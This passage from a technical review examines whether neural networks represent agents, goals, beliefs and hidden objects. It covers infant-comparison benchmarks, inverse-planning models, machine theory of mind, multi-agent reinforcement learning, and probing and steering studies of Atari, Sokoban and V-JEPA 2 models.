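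| Inaccessible goal | The agent switches objects although its usual one is within reach | No difference (*p* = 0.891) | The video model was more surprised |
| Efficient agent | An agent that took short routes makes a needless detour | Looked longer (*p* = 0.008) | All were more surprised |
| Inefficient agent | An agent that always made detours makes another | No reliable difference (*p* = 0.119) | Not surprised |
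| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key that it no longer needs | No difference (*p* = 0.853) | More surprised, but only when the barrier was absent |

The infants passed the two tasks with the most support from earlier research, as had the 26 infants in a first experiment. Their failures on the other tasks may come from the animations. In the multi-agent task, for instance, the new agent appeared only in the expected ending, which may have drawn attention to that ending. The key was also a tool the infants had never handled.

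The networks' most telling failure was on the goal-directed task. All three had learned that agents move efficiently towards objects, but not which object the agent wanted. In Gandhi and colleagues' own tests, the two networks that process frames in order predicted a move to the nearer object about 70% of the time, whichever object the agent had preferred before.

Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently in new surroundings, because infants' responses on the inefficient-agent task did not differ significantly from those on the efficient-agent task. But responses on the inefficient-agent task did not differ significantly from indifference either, so whether infants have this expectation remains an open question.

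The researchers also measured the distance between each network's pattern of surprise and the infants' pattern. It was 0.30 for the video model, 0.32 for BC-RNN and 0.49 for BC-MLP. A viewer that was never surprised would have scored 0.14, closer than any of the networks, because 0.14 is the typical size of the infants' own preferences, in standard deviations. Since those preferences were weak, a system that gave strong, correct answers on all six tasks would also have been far from the infants' pattern.

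None of these networks learned by acting, because the benchmark only lets systems watch. That rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, but Gandhi and colleagues trained one network on recorded episodes with an added reward for getting close to the goal. It performed about as well as the networks that predict moves.

### Inverse planning

A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions will achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works out which goal would make them sensible. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, assume that an agent in state *s* with goal *g* chooses action *a* with probability

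π(*a* | *s*, *g*) = exp(*β* *Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ_*b* exp(*β* *Q*(*s*, *b*))

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with action *a*, and *b* runs over all the available actions. The number *β* measures efficiency. At zero the agent moves at random, and as *β* grows it comes closer to always taking the cheapest route. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

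*P*(*g* | path) ∝ *P*(*g*) Πₜ π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *g*)

Suppose the agent is in a corridor, with a ball four steps to the left and a cube four steps to the right. Each step has a cost of 1. If the agent wants the cube, reaching it takes 4 steps if the agent starts to the right and 6 if it starts to the left. With *β* = 1, it steps right with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88 and left with probability 0.12. If it wants the ball, the probabilities swap. Each step to the right therefore multiplies the odds that it wants the cube by about 7.4.

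In eight earlier clips, the agent chose the ball every time. An observer who started with no opinion about which object the agent prefers should now give the ball a probability of (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9. The agent then takes two steps towards the cube. The odds on the cube go from 1:9 to about 6:1, so its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.86. This change of 0.76 can serve as the surprise score. If the agent had moved towards the ball instead, the ball's probability would have risen from 0.90 to 0.998, a change of 0.10.

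The same calculation applies to the multi-agent task. The observer knows nothing about a new agent's preferences, so each object starts at 0.5 and the chosen one ends at 0.98. The change is 0.48 whichever object the new agent picks. The observer is therefore less surprised when the new agent chooses the cube than when the old one does.

Walls affect the calculation through *Q*. If the only way to the cube is through a gap on the left, a step to the left is evidence that the agent wants the cube.

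Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combined this surprise score with two others, one for sudden changes in an agent's apparent efficiency and one for movements that the model can't explain. The table shows how often their model and each of the three networks gave the higher surprise score to the unexpected ending. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video model | Inverse planning |
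|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% | 99.7% |
| Multi-agent | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% | 99.7% |
| Efficiency | 88.8% | 82.5% | 83.1% | 96.0% |
| Instrumental action | 67.0% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 98.5% |

BC-MLP's 26.3% is well below chance because the network learned where the agent goes instead of what it goes for.

The inverse-planning model had the idea of agents with goals built in. It assumed that agents prefer some objects to others, vary in efficiency, and give up on objects they can't reach. It also came with a planner and the rules of the grid, including what keys and locks do. It took the positions of things directly from the simulator's record, although a variant that started from 3D observations did about as well. Its success shows that the concepts of goal, preference and efficiency are enough to solve the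 benchmark, but not that a network would form them in training. It would also be an exaggeration to call the result infant-like, since the infants showed no reliable preference on four of the six tasks.

### AGENT and the limits of a learned theory of mind

Psychologists call the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others "theory of mind". The best-known attempt to train a network to do this is ToMnet, from *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018). ToMnet takes a record of an agent's past behaviour, compresses it into a list of numbers that represents the agent's character, and uses those numbers to predict what the agent will do next. The three networks that Stojnić and colleagues tested use the same approach.

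Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, compared a version of ToMnet directly with inverse planning. Their benchmark, which the Machine Common Sense programme also supported, has 8,400 3D animations of a sphere, cone or cube that walks, jumps and climbs. It covers four scenarios:

- Goal preferences: the agent should go to the object it chose before, wherever that object is now.
- Action efficiency: it should stop jumping once the wall has gone.
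- Unobserved constraints: if it jumps behind a screen, there should turn out to be something there to jump over.
- Cost–reward trade-offs: if it climbs a medium wall for one object but not for another, it should choose the first when both are available.

The inverse-planning model, BIPaCK, rebuilds each scene in a physics engine and tries out different rewards and costs for the agent. It then measures how far the agent's actual path departs from the paths it would have planned. The learned model, ToMnet-G, predicts the path from the agent's earlier behaviour. Individual people rated the surprising video as more surprising than the expected one 91% of the time. The two models scored as follows:

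| | Trained on everything | One type of trial left out of training | One scenario left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet-G | 90% | 65% | 71% |
| BIPaCK | 96% | 94% | 94% |

Scores for individual types of trial suggest that the fully trained ToMnet-G is not as close to human performance as it appears. It scored 100% on goal-preference trials in which the agent always avoids the object behind the harder obstacle, but only 57% and 67% where that cue was missing.

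In the most revealing trials, the surprising agent passes straight through a wall. ToMnet-G scored 100% on these when it had trained on such trials and 5% when it hadn't. A path through the wall is close to a straight line, so a network that has learned only that agents take short paths will rate it as quite plausible. To predict an agent's behavior properly, a model must also represent agents as solid objects.

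BIPaCK generalises better because it has less to learn from training. Shu and colleagues built in the planner, the physics engine and the assumption that goals are objects. In the main results, both models also received each item's position and a label saying whether it was an agent, an object or an obstacle, so neither had to tell agents from objects. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark also makes this distinction easy, because whatever moves around the grid by itself is always the agent.

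### Whether something is an agent in the first place

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) addresses the question that these benchmarks do not cover. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some things by mechanism and others by beliefs and desires, depending on which explanation works better. Mechanism works better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws predict its curve and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. Desires work better for a Go-playing network, because its mechanism is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. A thermostat is a borderline case.

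Their test compares how well the two kinds of explanation fit an observed path. A "device" follows a rule that maps its situation to its next move, and an "agent" tries to reach a goal. If the two are equally likely at the start,

*P*(agent | path) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device)

where each *M* is the probability of the path, averaged over all explanations of that kind.

In the example world, a triangle can move in four directions, and there are four coloured balloons it might want. Suppose it moves six cells through empty space, straight to the red balloon. The agent explanation gives this path a probability of about ¼ × 1/7 = 0.036, where ¼ is the chance that red is the goal and 1/7 comes from averaging over how often the agent might make mistakes. The device explanation allows for any habit of movement, so it spreads probability over more paths and gives this one 3! × 6!/9! = 0.012.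 The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.75.

The test would also classify a ball that happened to roll to the balloon as an agent. An observer who knew how balls roll would have a better device explanation and reach a different verdict. Orseau and colleagues intend the test to be relative to the observer, but this means that a learner needs a good understanding of physics before it can tell that something is not an agent.

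*Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes a stricter, causal definition, in which an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. A trained policy generally doesn't qualify, because it behaves the same way when those consequences change, but the training process that produced it does, because it adapts. A simulated rival with a fixed policy is therefore not an agent by this definition, though it is by the looser one. The looser definition is enough for someone who only needs to predict the rival, but it may mislead anyone who wants to know how the rival would respond to a new situation.

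### Beliefs and physical contact

People act on what they believe, which may be false. In the classic false-belief test, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and somebody else moves it. A child who understands beliefs expects the first person to look in the old place. Rabinowitz and colleagues reported that their network, ToMnet, could predict such behaviour. In *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin describe rebuilding the network and repeating the test. Their version also predicted paths accurately, but about a tenth of its training data was false-belief scenes, and they attribute its success mainly to recognising familiar patterns.

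In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network that represents desires and beliefs separately. Each simulated pedestrian walks to one of 24 destinations and may wrongly believe that some of them are closed. From the pedestrian's past and current paths, the network estimates what the pedestrian wants and which destinations the pedestrian thinks are open. It then predicts the destination from those estimates and the current path.

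With half the path visible, the network identified the right destination 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an inverse planner with an accurate model of how the pedestrians moved. With the whole path visible, the network was right 55.6% of the time and the planner 93.1%.

The researchers also changed the estimates directly, which changed the network's predictions. Replacing the estimated desire with a hand-made one for a different kind of place raised the predicted probability of those places by 0.34 on average. Marking the real destination as closed lowered its predicted probability.

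But the network estimates desires and beliefs because the researchers supplied the correct answers during training. They explicitly do not claim that a network could identify desires and beliefs from behaviour alone. The belief estimates are also poor, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of only 33% for detecting false beliefs. When the researchers removed the belief part, the network predicted destinations about as well as before. Training on prediction alone would therefore have done little to make this network learn about beliefs.

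For *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 500 animations of two figures in a space with walls and movable discs. The figures can push and pull each other, and they help, hinder or ignore each other. People identified the figures' goals correctly 78% of the time and their relationship (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89% of the time.

The model SIMPLE estimates each figure's goal, attitude and strength, simulates the scene in a physics engine, and keeps the estimates that reproduce what happened. Its judgments of goals correlated with people's at 0.82. The correlation was below 0.6 for every alternative, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model.

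Physics matters for recognising conflict. In one scene, two figures hold the same disc and pull it towards different corners. The figures and the disc move together, so the scene looks much like two friends carrying something. SocialGNN, a network trained on these animations, misjudged the relationship in every competing scene, while SIMPLE was right 91% of the time. SIMPLE was less accurate at naming the exact goals in those scenes (59%, against 76% for people), and it needs many simulations for each judgment. It also starts with a planner and a physics engine, so it is better evidence about how people may understand such scenes than about what a network learns.

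### When other agents are part of the environment

An agent trained by reward gets no labels for what others want, and nothing in the usual method requires it to treat them as agents. Suppose that the learner takes action *a* while another agent takes action *b*, and that *T* gives the probability of each next state. From the learner's side, the world then behaves like this:

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ_*b* π_other(*b* | *s*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*)

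The other agent's action is no longer a separate variable after the sum. As long as that agent's policy stays fixed, the learner faces an ordinary environment in which the other agent is no different in kind from a conveyor belt. Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh, also in the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, note that most multi-agent reinforcement learning treats other agents as part of the environment.

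A network might still learn to represent other agents' goals because doing so helps it earn reward. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, looked for such representations in three agents that earn reward by covering three landmarks without colliding. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers trained a probe to predict from one agent's network which landmark another agent would end up covering. The probe was right 50–70% of the time on the network's first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. It did worse on the network's raw input, so the network had made the information easier to read.

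"Intention" may be too strong a word for what the probe found. Each agent's input includes the others' positions but not their speed or direction, and the networks have no memory, so an agent can't tell which way a partner is heading. The probe could get a similar result if the network only computed which landmark is nearest to each partner, and this would also explain why the probe beat chance at the first step. The researchers did not intervene on the network, so it is unclear whether the agent uses this information.

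The agents' behaviour with unfamiliar partners is more informative. Under the standard training method, each agent had come to favour one landmark. The researchers paired one agent at a time with two programs that always go to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. An agent that favoured landmark 3 completed the task in 78% of episodes when that landmark was free, and in 2–5% when it was taken. An agent that could infer its partners' goals should have gone to whichever landmark was free, but this one had learned a habit that suited the partners it trained with. Shuffling the agents' roles between episodes improved their performance with unfamiliar partners.

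A more recent experiment uses agents with memory. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), trained agents to play a version of the cooking game Overcooked with a range of partners. To see whether an agent had formed some model of its partner, they swapped the partner halfway through an episode. If the agent relies on what it has learned about partner *i*, the arrival of partner *j* should disrupt it. The measure is the average over all pairs of

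Δ_*ij* = *J*_*ii* − *J*_*ij*

where *J*_*ii* is the score with the same partner throughout and *J*_*ij* is the score with the swap. The researchers compared five methods of producing training partners:

| Source of training partners | Average loss from a swap | Score with unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| FCP | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 6.59 | 0.46 |
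| QD | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The agent that lost most from a swap also played best with unfamiliar partners. The QD agent lost nothing from a swap and played worst with unfamiliar partners, even though its training partners varied most in which kitchen jobs they did. It seems to have learned to play in a way that ignores its partner, so training with many kinds of partner evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to model them.

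The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.7, but with only five methods, a correlation at least that high would arise by chance about 12% of the time. A loss after a partner swap also shows only that the agent's memory holds something specific to the old partner. That could be an idea of what the partner wants, or just a habit of leaving onions on a certain counter.

Designers can train an agent to represent things that reward alone doesn't teach it. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a separate network on labels from the Overcooked simulator, such as whether the partner intends to pick up an onion. This gives the agent a representation of its partner's intentions, but only the ones that the designers listed.

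### From agent to person

These tests all use moving figures with goals, but none measures whether a model represents a figure as having experiences, interests or moral standing. Gandhi and colleagues say their benchmark covers only intentions, and they leave perceptions and beliefs to future tests. Even those tests would not show that a model represents a figure in these ways, because it can predict where someone will look for a marble without representing that anything matters to them.

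The gap is easy to see in the inverse-planning models because their variables are explicit. BIPaCK represents an agent by the reward it gets from each object and the cost of each movement. That cost is a weighted sum of forces, so it measures how hard the agent has to push, but not whether pushing hurts. SIMPLE can recognise that one figure is hindering another. This requires it to represent both figures' goals, but not to represent being hindered as bad for the victim. The abilities needed for a perfect score on all these tests would help the warehouse agent predict where a bystander will walk, but would not give it any more reason to stop.

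Researchers could test whether an agent represents a setback to another creature before that creature's behaviour changes. Suppose a simulated creature stores food and wanders off, and something destroys the food while it is away. The creature behaves as before until it returns, but its interests have already suffered, at least in the thin sense that its goal is now out of reach. The simulator records both the goal and the loss, so researchers could compare those records with what the agent represents right after seeing the food destroyed. They could not check in the same way whether the agent represents the creature's experience, because the simulator has no record of it.

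## What probes of trained networks find

To compare a simulator's record with what an agent represents, researchers have to examine the agent's network, usually with a probe. Some of the networks in these studies belong to agents that learned to play video games from rewards, so they closely resemble the agent that looks for a ball behind a wall. The others learned from recorded video, without choosing any actions.

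### Reading a fact and changing it

A network turns each image into lists of numbers, one list per layer. A linear probe takes one of these lists, *h*, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The researcher runs the network on thousands of images, looks up the true answer for each in the simulator's record, and adjusts the probe's weights until the scores match the answers. The network doesn't change. Then the researcher tests the probe on new images. For a quantity such as the ball's position, the usual measure is *R*², which is 1 for a perfect reading, 0 for a probe that does only as well as always guessing the average, and negative for a probe that does worse.

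A probe's high score may have little to do with what the network learned, because the probed property may be just as easy to read from the raw pixels. Careful researchers therefore train the same probe on the pixels and on an untrained network. A larger probe can find information that a linear one misses, but it may also compute some of what the researcher then credits to the network.

None of these controls shows that the network uses the information, which takes an intervention. The simplest kind pushes the internal activity in the direction of the probe's own weights:

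*h*′ = *h* + *α* *w*/‖*w*‖

If *w* points towards "the ball is on the right", an agent that uses this information should now go right.

Any large enough push to a network's activations will disrupt it, so a push along the probe's weight vector *w* should be compared with random pushes of the same size. The effect also has to show up somewhere other than in the probe, because a push of size *α* along *w* automatically raises the probe's score by *α*‖*w*‖. With weights of 3 and 4, ‖*w*‖ is 5, so a push of size 2 raises the score by 10 even if the network doesn't use either activation.

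### Ball positions in two Atari world models

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed the world models of IRIS and DIAMOND, two agents that learn Atari games by practising inside their own predictions. IRIS describes each image with 16 symbols and predicts the symbols for the next image. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. Zhang took 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong, and read the objects' true positions from the games' memory. The table gives *R*² for linear probes on Breakout.

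| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A probe can read the paddle and the score straight from the pixels, so they are no evidence of what the models learned. The ball's position is better evidence, because a probe can't read it from the pixels but can read it fairly well from both models, with figures rising to 0.97 and 0.98 in Pong. But the part of IRIS that encodes single images already reaches 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the ten layers that predict what comes next add only 0.02. These models have learned to find a small object in plain view, which is a lesser ability than keeping track of a hidden one.

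Zhang then shifted the activity of a middle layer of IRIS along the probes' directions while the network predicted Breakout. Larger shifts changed the predictions more (a correlation of at least 0.96), and Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because larger shifts in random directions would probably also change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no such comparison. Zhang also measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. Shifts along the ball probe's direction had about a sixteenth of the effect of shifts along the paddle probe's.

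### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The evidence that networks use what probes find is much better in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so one bad push may make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reward over 250 million steps. The agent is just a network with memory that turns the board into a move, with no separate world model.

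Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if it ever did. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's memory than when given the board itself. When their outputs are drawn as arrows on the board, the arrows tend to form routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plan decoded by the probes became more accurate during the wait.

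They then designed levels with a short route and a long route. To steer the agent onto the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and the vector for the correct direction to the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate at each of the network's three layers.

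| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's route, using the probe's vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's route, using random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route, using the probe's vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route, using random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size put the agent on the long route about 30% of the time, so a study without this comparison could easily mistake disrupting the agent for controlling it. Here the gap between the random vectors and the chosen ones is wide, and the measured outcome is the agent's behavior rather than a probe's output.

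In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on hard levels not designed for it. Their probe for the boxes' directions was accurate (an F1 score of 86%), and changing the representation it read changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases. This rose to 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any of them. Their probe for the agent's direction was fairly accurate (72%), but changing the representation it read had the intended effect in only 7% of cases.

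A failed intervention is weak evidence that a network does not use the information a probe finds in it. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square of the agent's planned route and suspect that the rest of the old plan, which they left in place, disrupted the network. Bush and colleagues changed a whole stretch of the route in the same kind of agent, using the same kind of probe, and controlled the agent more than 90% of the time.

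These findings imply less about objects than about planning. Both networks received a board with every wall, box and target already marked by type, so neither had to discover that there are boxes. Nothing in Sokoban is ever hidden. The networks also represent the plan square by square, so a box that will cross three squares appears as three arrows, and the probes don't show whether the network treats it as the same box throughout. These agents demonstrably use a representation of where boxes will go, but it is still open whether they represent a box as a lasting object.

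### Strong Pong players with weak models of the ball

An agent can also play well with a world model that loses track of the ball. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this without a probe. They trained five agents with world models, froze each model, and trained a new player from scratch entirely inside it. They then tested the new player on the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

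| World model | Original agent | New player trained inside the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The reason is visible in the games the models generate. When an unfamiliar player is in control, balls vanish or turn round in mid-flight, and in one model the player's paddle disappears. The pattern extends beyond Pong. In tests of four of the models on 26 Atari games, the new players did worse than the original agents in at least 22.

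DIAMOND appears in both Atari studies. Zhang's probe recovered the Pong ball's position from it almost perfectly, yet a player trained inside another copy of DIAMOND lost badly. The results are compatible because Zhang used frames from the real game, where the ball is always present, whereas a model generating the game has to keep producing the ball itself.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the original agents perform adequately because their models keep learning from fresh play, so the models only need to be accurate about situations close to those the agent currently encounters. When they froze the models partway through training, two agents got clearly worse and one slightly worse, which partly supports the idea. The idea also fits the principle of value equivalence, which holds that a model only needs to be accurate about what affects reward.

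Another likely cause is the size of the ball. If it covers 4 pixels of an image of 64 by 64, a model that erases it still gets 99.9% of the picture right. Lu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that averages the error over the ball's pixels alone:

*L* = Σₚ *m*ₚ(*x*ₚ − *x̂*ₚ)² / max(1, Σₚ *m*ₚ)

Here *x* is the true image, *x̂* is the predicted one, and *m* is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. In a separate comparison, players trained inside the improved models scored 6 to 12 points higher for four of the five designs, though still far below 21. But the researchers had to decide that the ball mattered and mark its pixels, and somebody would have to do the same for bystanders in the warehouse.

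### Physics by layer in V-JEPA 2

Researchers have probed video models more closely than game-playing agents. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 to tell possible IntPhys clips from impossible ones. Accuracy stays near 50% in the early layers, jumps to 85–95% about a third of the way through, and declines towards the output. The jump comes at the same relative depth in all three model sizes.

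The same jump appears when the probe has to tell whether a clip's frames have been shuffled, but not when it has to count objects or recognise things in photographs. The network therefore seems to become sensitive, a third of the way in, to whether a whole clip is coherent over time, and physics is only one part of that.

To find out what produces it, the researchers stopped the attention units in those layers from combining information from neighbouring patches and moments. Accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78% to between 52% and 62%, depending on the method, while accuracy on photographs fell by at most 3.4 points. The researchers changed the network's workings directly, but they still measured the effect with probes.

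A physics engine keeps a record of each object's position, speed and direction. Joseph and colleagues looked for something similar and didn't find it. In clips of a single rolling ball, they could read the direction of motion from patches all over the picture, not only those containing the ball. The information was spread over 40 to 50 dimensions. Shifting the network's activations along one of these dimensions left the probe's reading more than 80° from the target direction, while shifting them along all the dimensions together brought it within half a degree.

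The dimensions that carry direction also overlap little with those that separate possible clips from impossible ones. The researchers take this as evidence against a shared physical state that serves many purposes. The two probes do read different features, but the network could still compute one feature from the other in a way that linear probes can't detect. Either way, a designer who wanted to attach a goal to "the vase" would find no single variable to attach it to.

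Other probes give less encouraging results. Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, cite a September 2026 study by Musa and others in which V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 stayed near chance on intuitive physics. Results can depend heavily on the choice of probe and clips. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, a linear probe on the original V-JEPA classified both clips correctly in 47.5% of matched pairs, where chance is 25%. A probe that compares different moments of the clip reached 95%. On IntPhys 2, the same change of probe raised VideoMAE's score from 31% to 74%, where chance is one in six. Each comparison used the same features, so a claim that a network "represents" physics is hard to interpret without knowing which probe was used.

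### A steering result that was bound to happen

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, aimed to show that such a representation can be controlled as well as read. Alam trained a linear probe to recognise impossible IntPhys clips from layer 5 of a 12-layer VideoMAE, a network that had learned by filling in missing pixels, and then shifted that layer's activity along the probe's weights. Every test clip was classified as impossible after a shift of 5 in one direction, and as possible after an equal shift in the other. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE can be steered directly.

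The same layer-5 probe supplied the direction and measured the effect, so its score had to rise, for the arithmetical reason above. Alam also reports that pushes at layers 6 to 11 had no effect and takes this as a sign that the representation is localised, but changing a later layer cannot alter what a probe reads at an earlier one. Pushes at layers 0 to 4 did carry through to layer 5, which the method did not guarantee.

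The probe was right about 70% of the time at both layer 0 and layer 5, so it may have picked up something simpler than physics. A convincing experiment would alter VideoMAE's internal activity and check whether the model then fills in the missing pixels differently, for instance by drawing a ball where it had drawn an empty floor. Alam leaves that test for future work.

### The belief probe

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) probed V-JEPA 2 for object permanence by testing whether its prediction still contains a ball that has gone out of sight. They froze both the model's encoder and its predictor, which estimates the features of whatever is hidden.

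Their clips show a ball rolling along a row, sometimes with other shapes moving above it. At a certain moment the clip splits into two versions. In one the ball rolls on and in the other it vanishes. From that moment the researchers hide the strip along which the ball was rolling, so both versions look identical to the model, and the predictor has to fill in the strip. They then compare its prediction *ẑ* with the features that the encoder computes from each full version:

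*e* = ( ‖*ẑ* − *z*_absent‖₁ − ‖*ẑ* − *z*_present‖₁ ) / ‖*z*_present − *z*_absent‖₁

This signed distance is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the version with the ball, −1 if it exactly matches the version without it, and 0 if it is equally far from both. Suppose the prediction is 0.55 from "absent" and 0.45 from "present", and those two versions are 0.5 apart. Then *e* is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the scene counts as one where the model predicts the ball.

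The table shows the percentage of 60 scenes that count this way for the middle-sized version of V-JEPA 2. The scenes in the control rows never contained a ball. The "copy" rows show how a system would score if it repeated its last view.

| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving ball, control | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
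| Moving ball, copy | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 | 8 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 25 |
| Stationary ball, control | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Stationary ball, copy | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 | 100 |

The moving ball disappears from the model's prediction within about 0.3 seconds, and smaller and larger versions of the model lose it just as fast. The stationary ball lasts longer, but a system that just repeated its last input would preserve it better.

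The "gone" verdict, however, reflects only a small change in signed distance, from +0.014 to −0.030 between the first two columns. On a scale from 0 (no ball) to 1 (ball), the prediction after half a second was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the control and 0.87 for the copy. So the prediction still contains a trace of the ball, about 40% of what copying would keep, measured from the control. This might be enough to pass IntPhys, where the slightest difference between two matched clips counts as a success.

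The predictor loses track of the ball even though it has the information it needs. In another set of clips, an opaque box closes over the ball and carries it along. A linear probe on the encoder's features for the closed box detected whether a ball was inside with 91–100% accuracy throughout the next 3.5 seconds. But the predictor predicted a ball in only 5% of scenes when the box opened after half a second, and in none when it opened after two seconds. The encoder's probe, applied to the predictor's output, detected the ball in 2% of scenes at half a second. The encoder has an advantage because it processes the whole clip at once, including the frames in which the ball went in, but the predictor also has access to those frames.

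The results depend heavily on the test setup. V-JEPA 2 trains with about 90% of the picture hidden, but in the main test nearly everything outside the strip is visible. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the area outside the strip, the middle-sized model kept the ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds, though the other two still lost it. They suspect that a predictor surrounded by visible background just continues the background. Another of their tests is consistent with this. When they revealed the ball again at the end of the clip, the model's prediction changed only for the moment right before the reveal and stayed empty for the rest of the gap.

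Two models of other kinds did no better with a ball inside a moving box. VideoMAE retained almost no information about the ball even without a box. Cosmos, which predicts video piece by piece, still predicted the ball after two seconds if the box stayed still, but not if it had moved.

### What extra training installed

Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for another 3,000 steps on computer-drawn scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. After this training, it predicted the ball in 100% of scenes where one had entered the box, however long the box had been shut, and in none of the scenes where the box had never held one. The perfect score is not very surprising, because the same program drew the training and test scenes, but the score was still 85–97% with backgrounds taken from real video.

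When the end of a clip showed an empty strip, the retrained predictor still kept predicting a ball in most scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. An ideal belief state would have changed to reflect the later frames, so Xie and Alanwar call what they installed a prior.

Training with the container exercise also raised the model's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%, which seems to show that the benchmark measures object permanence. To check this, the researchers trained other copies of the model on similar scenes without the exercise.

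| Extra training | Expects a ball in a closed box | Expects a moving ball after 1.07 s | IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–17% | 3% | 84.2% |
| Balls going into boxes | 100% | – | 93.3% |
| Moving objects, no container exercise | 0–30% | 88% | 94.3% |
| Objects that never move | 0–30% | 18% | 93.8% |
| Objects that jump to a random place in every frame | 0–30% | 58% | 88.7% |

Training without containers raised the IntPhys score as much as training with them. Even training on scenes in which no object persists from one frame to the next added 4.5 points, presumably because it adapted the predictor to computer graphics. Averaging the surprise differently changes the order of the last three rows. Garrido and colleagues are right that V-JEPA separates possible clips from impossible ones, but the score can evidently rise without a better grasp of hidden objects.

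Xie and Alanwar edited footage of real hands to add a coin to an open palm before the hand closed. A predictor trained on such clips predicted a coin in any hand that had once held one, even if the coin had visibly been taken away first. After they also trained the encoder and included clips of the coin being removed, the model got all three cases (coin inside, coin removed, no coin) right on eight new events, but its IntPhys score fell to about 29%, well below chance.

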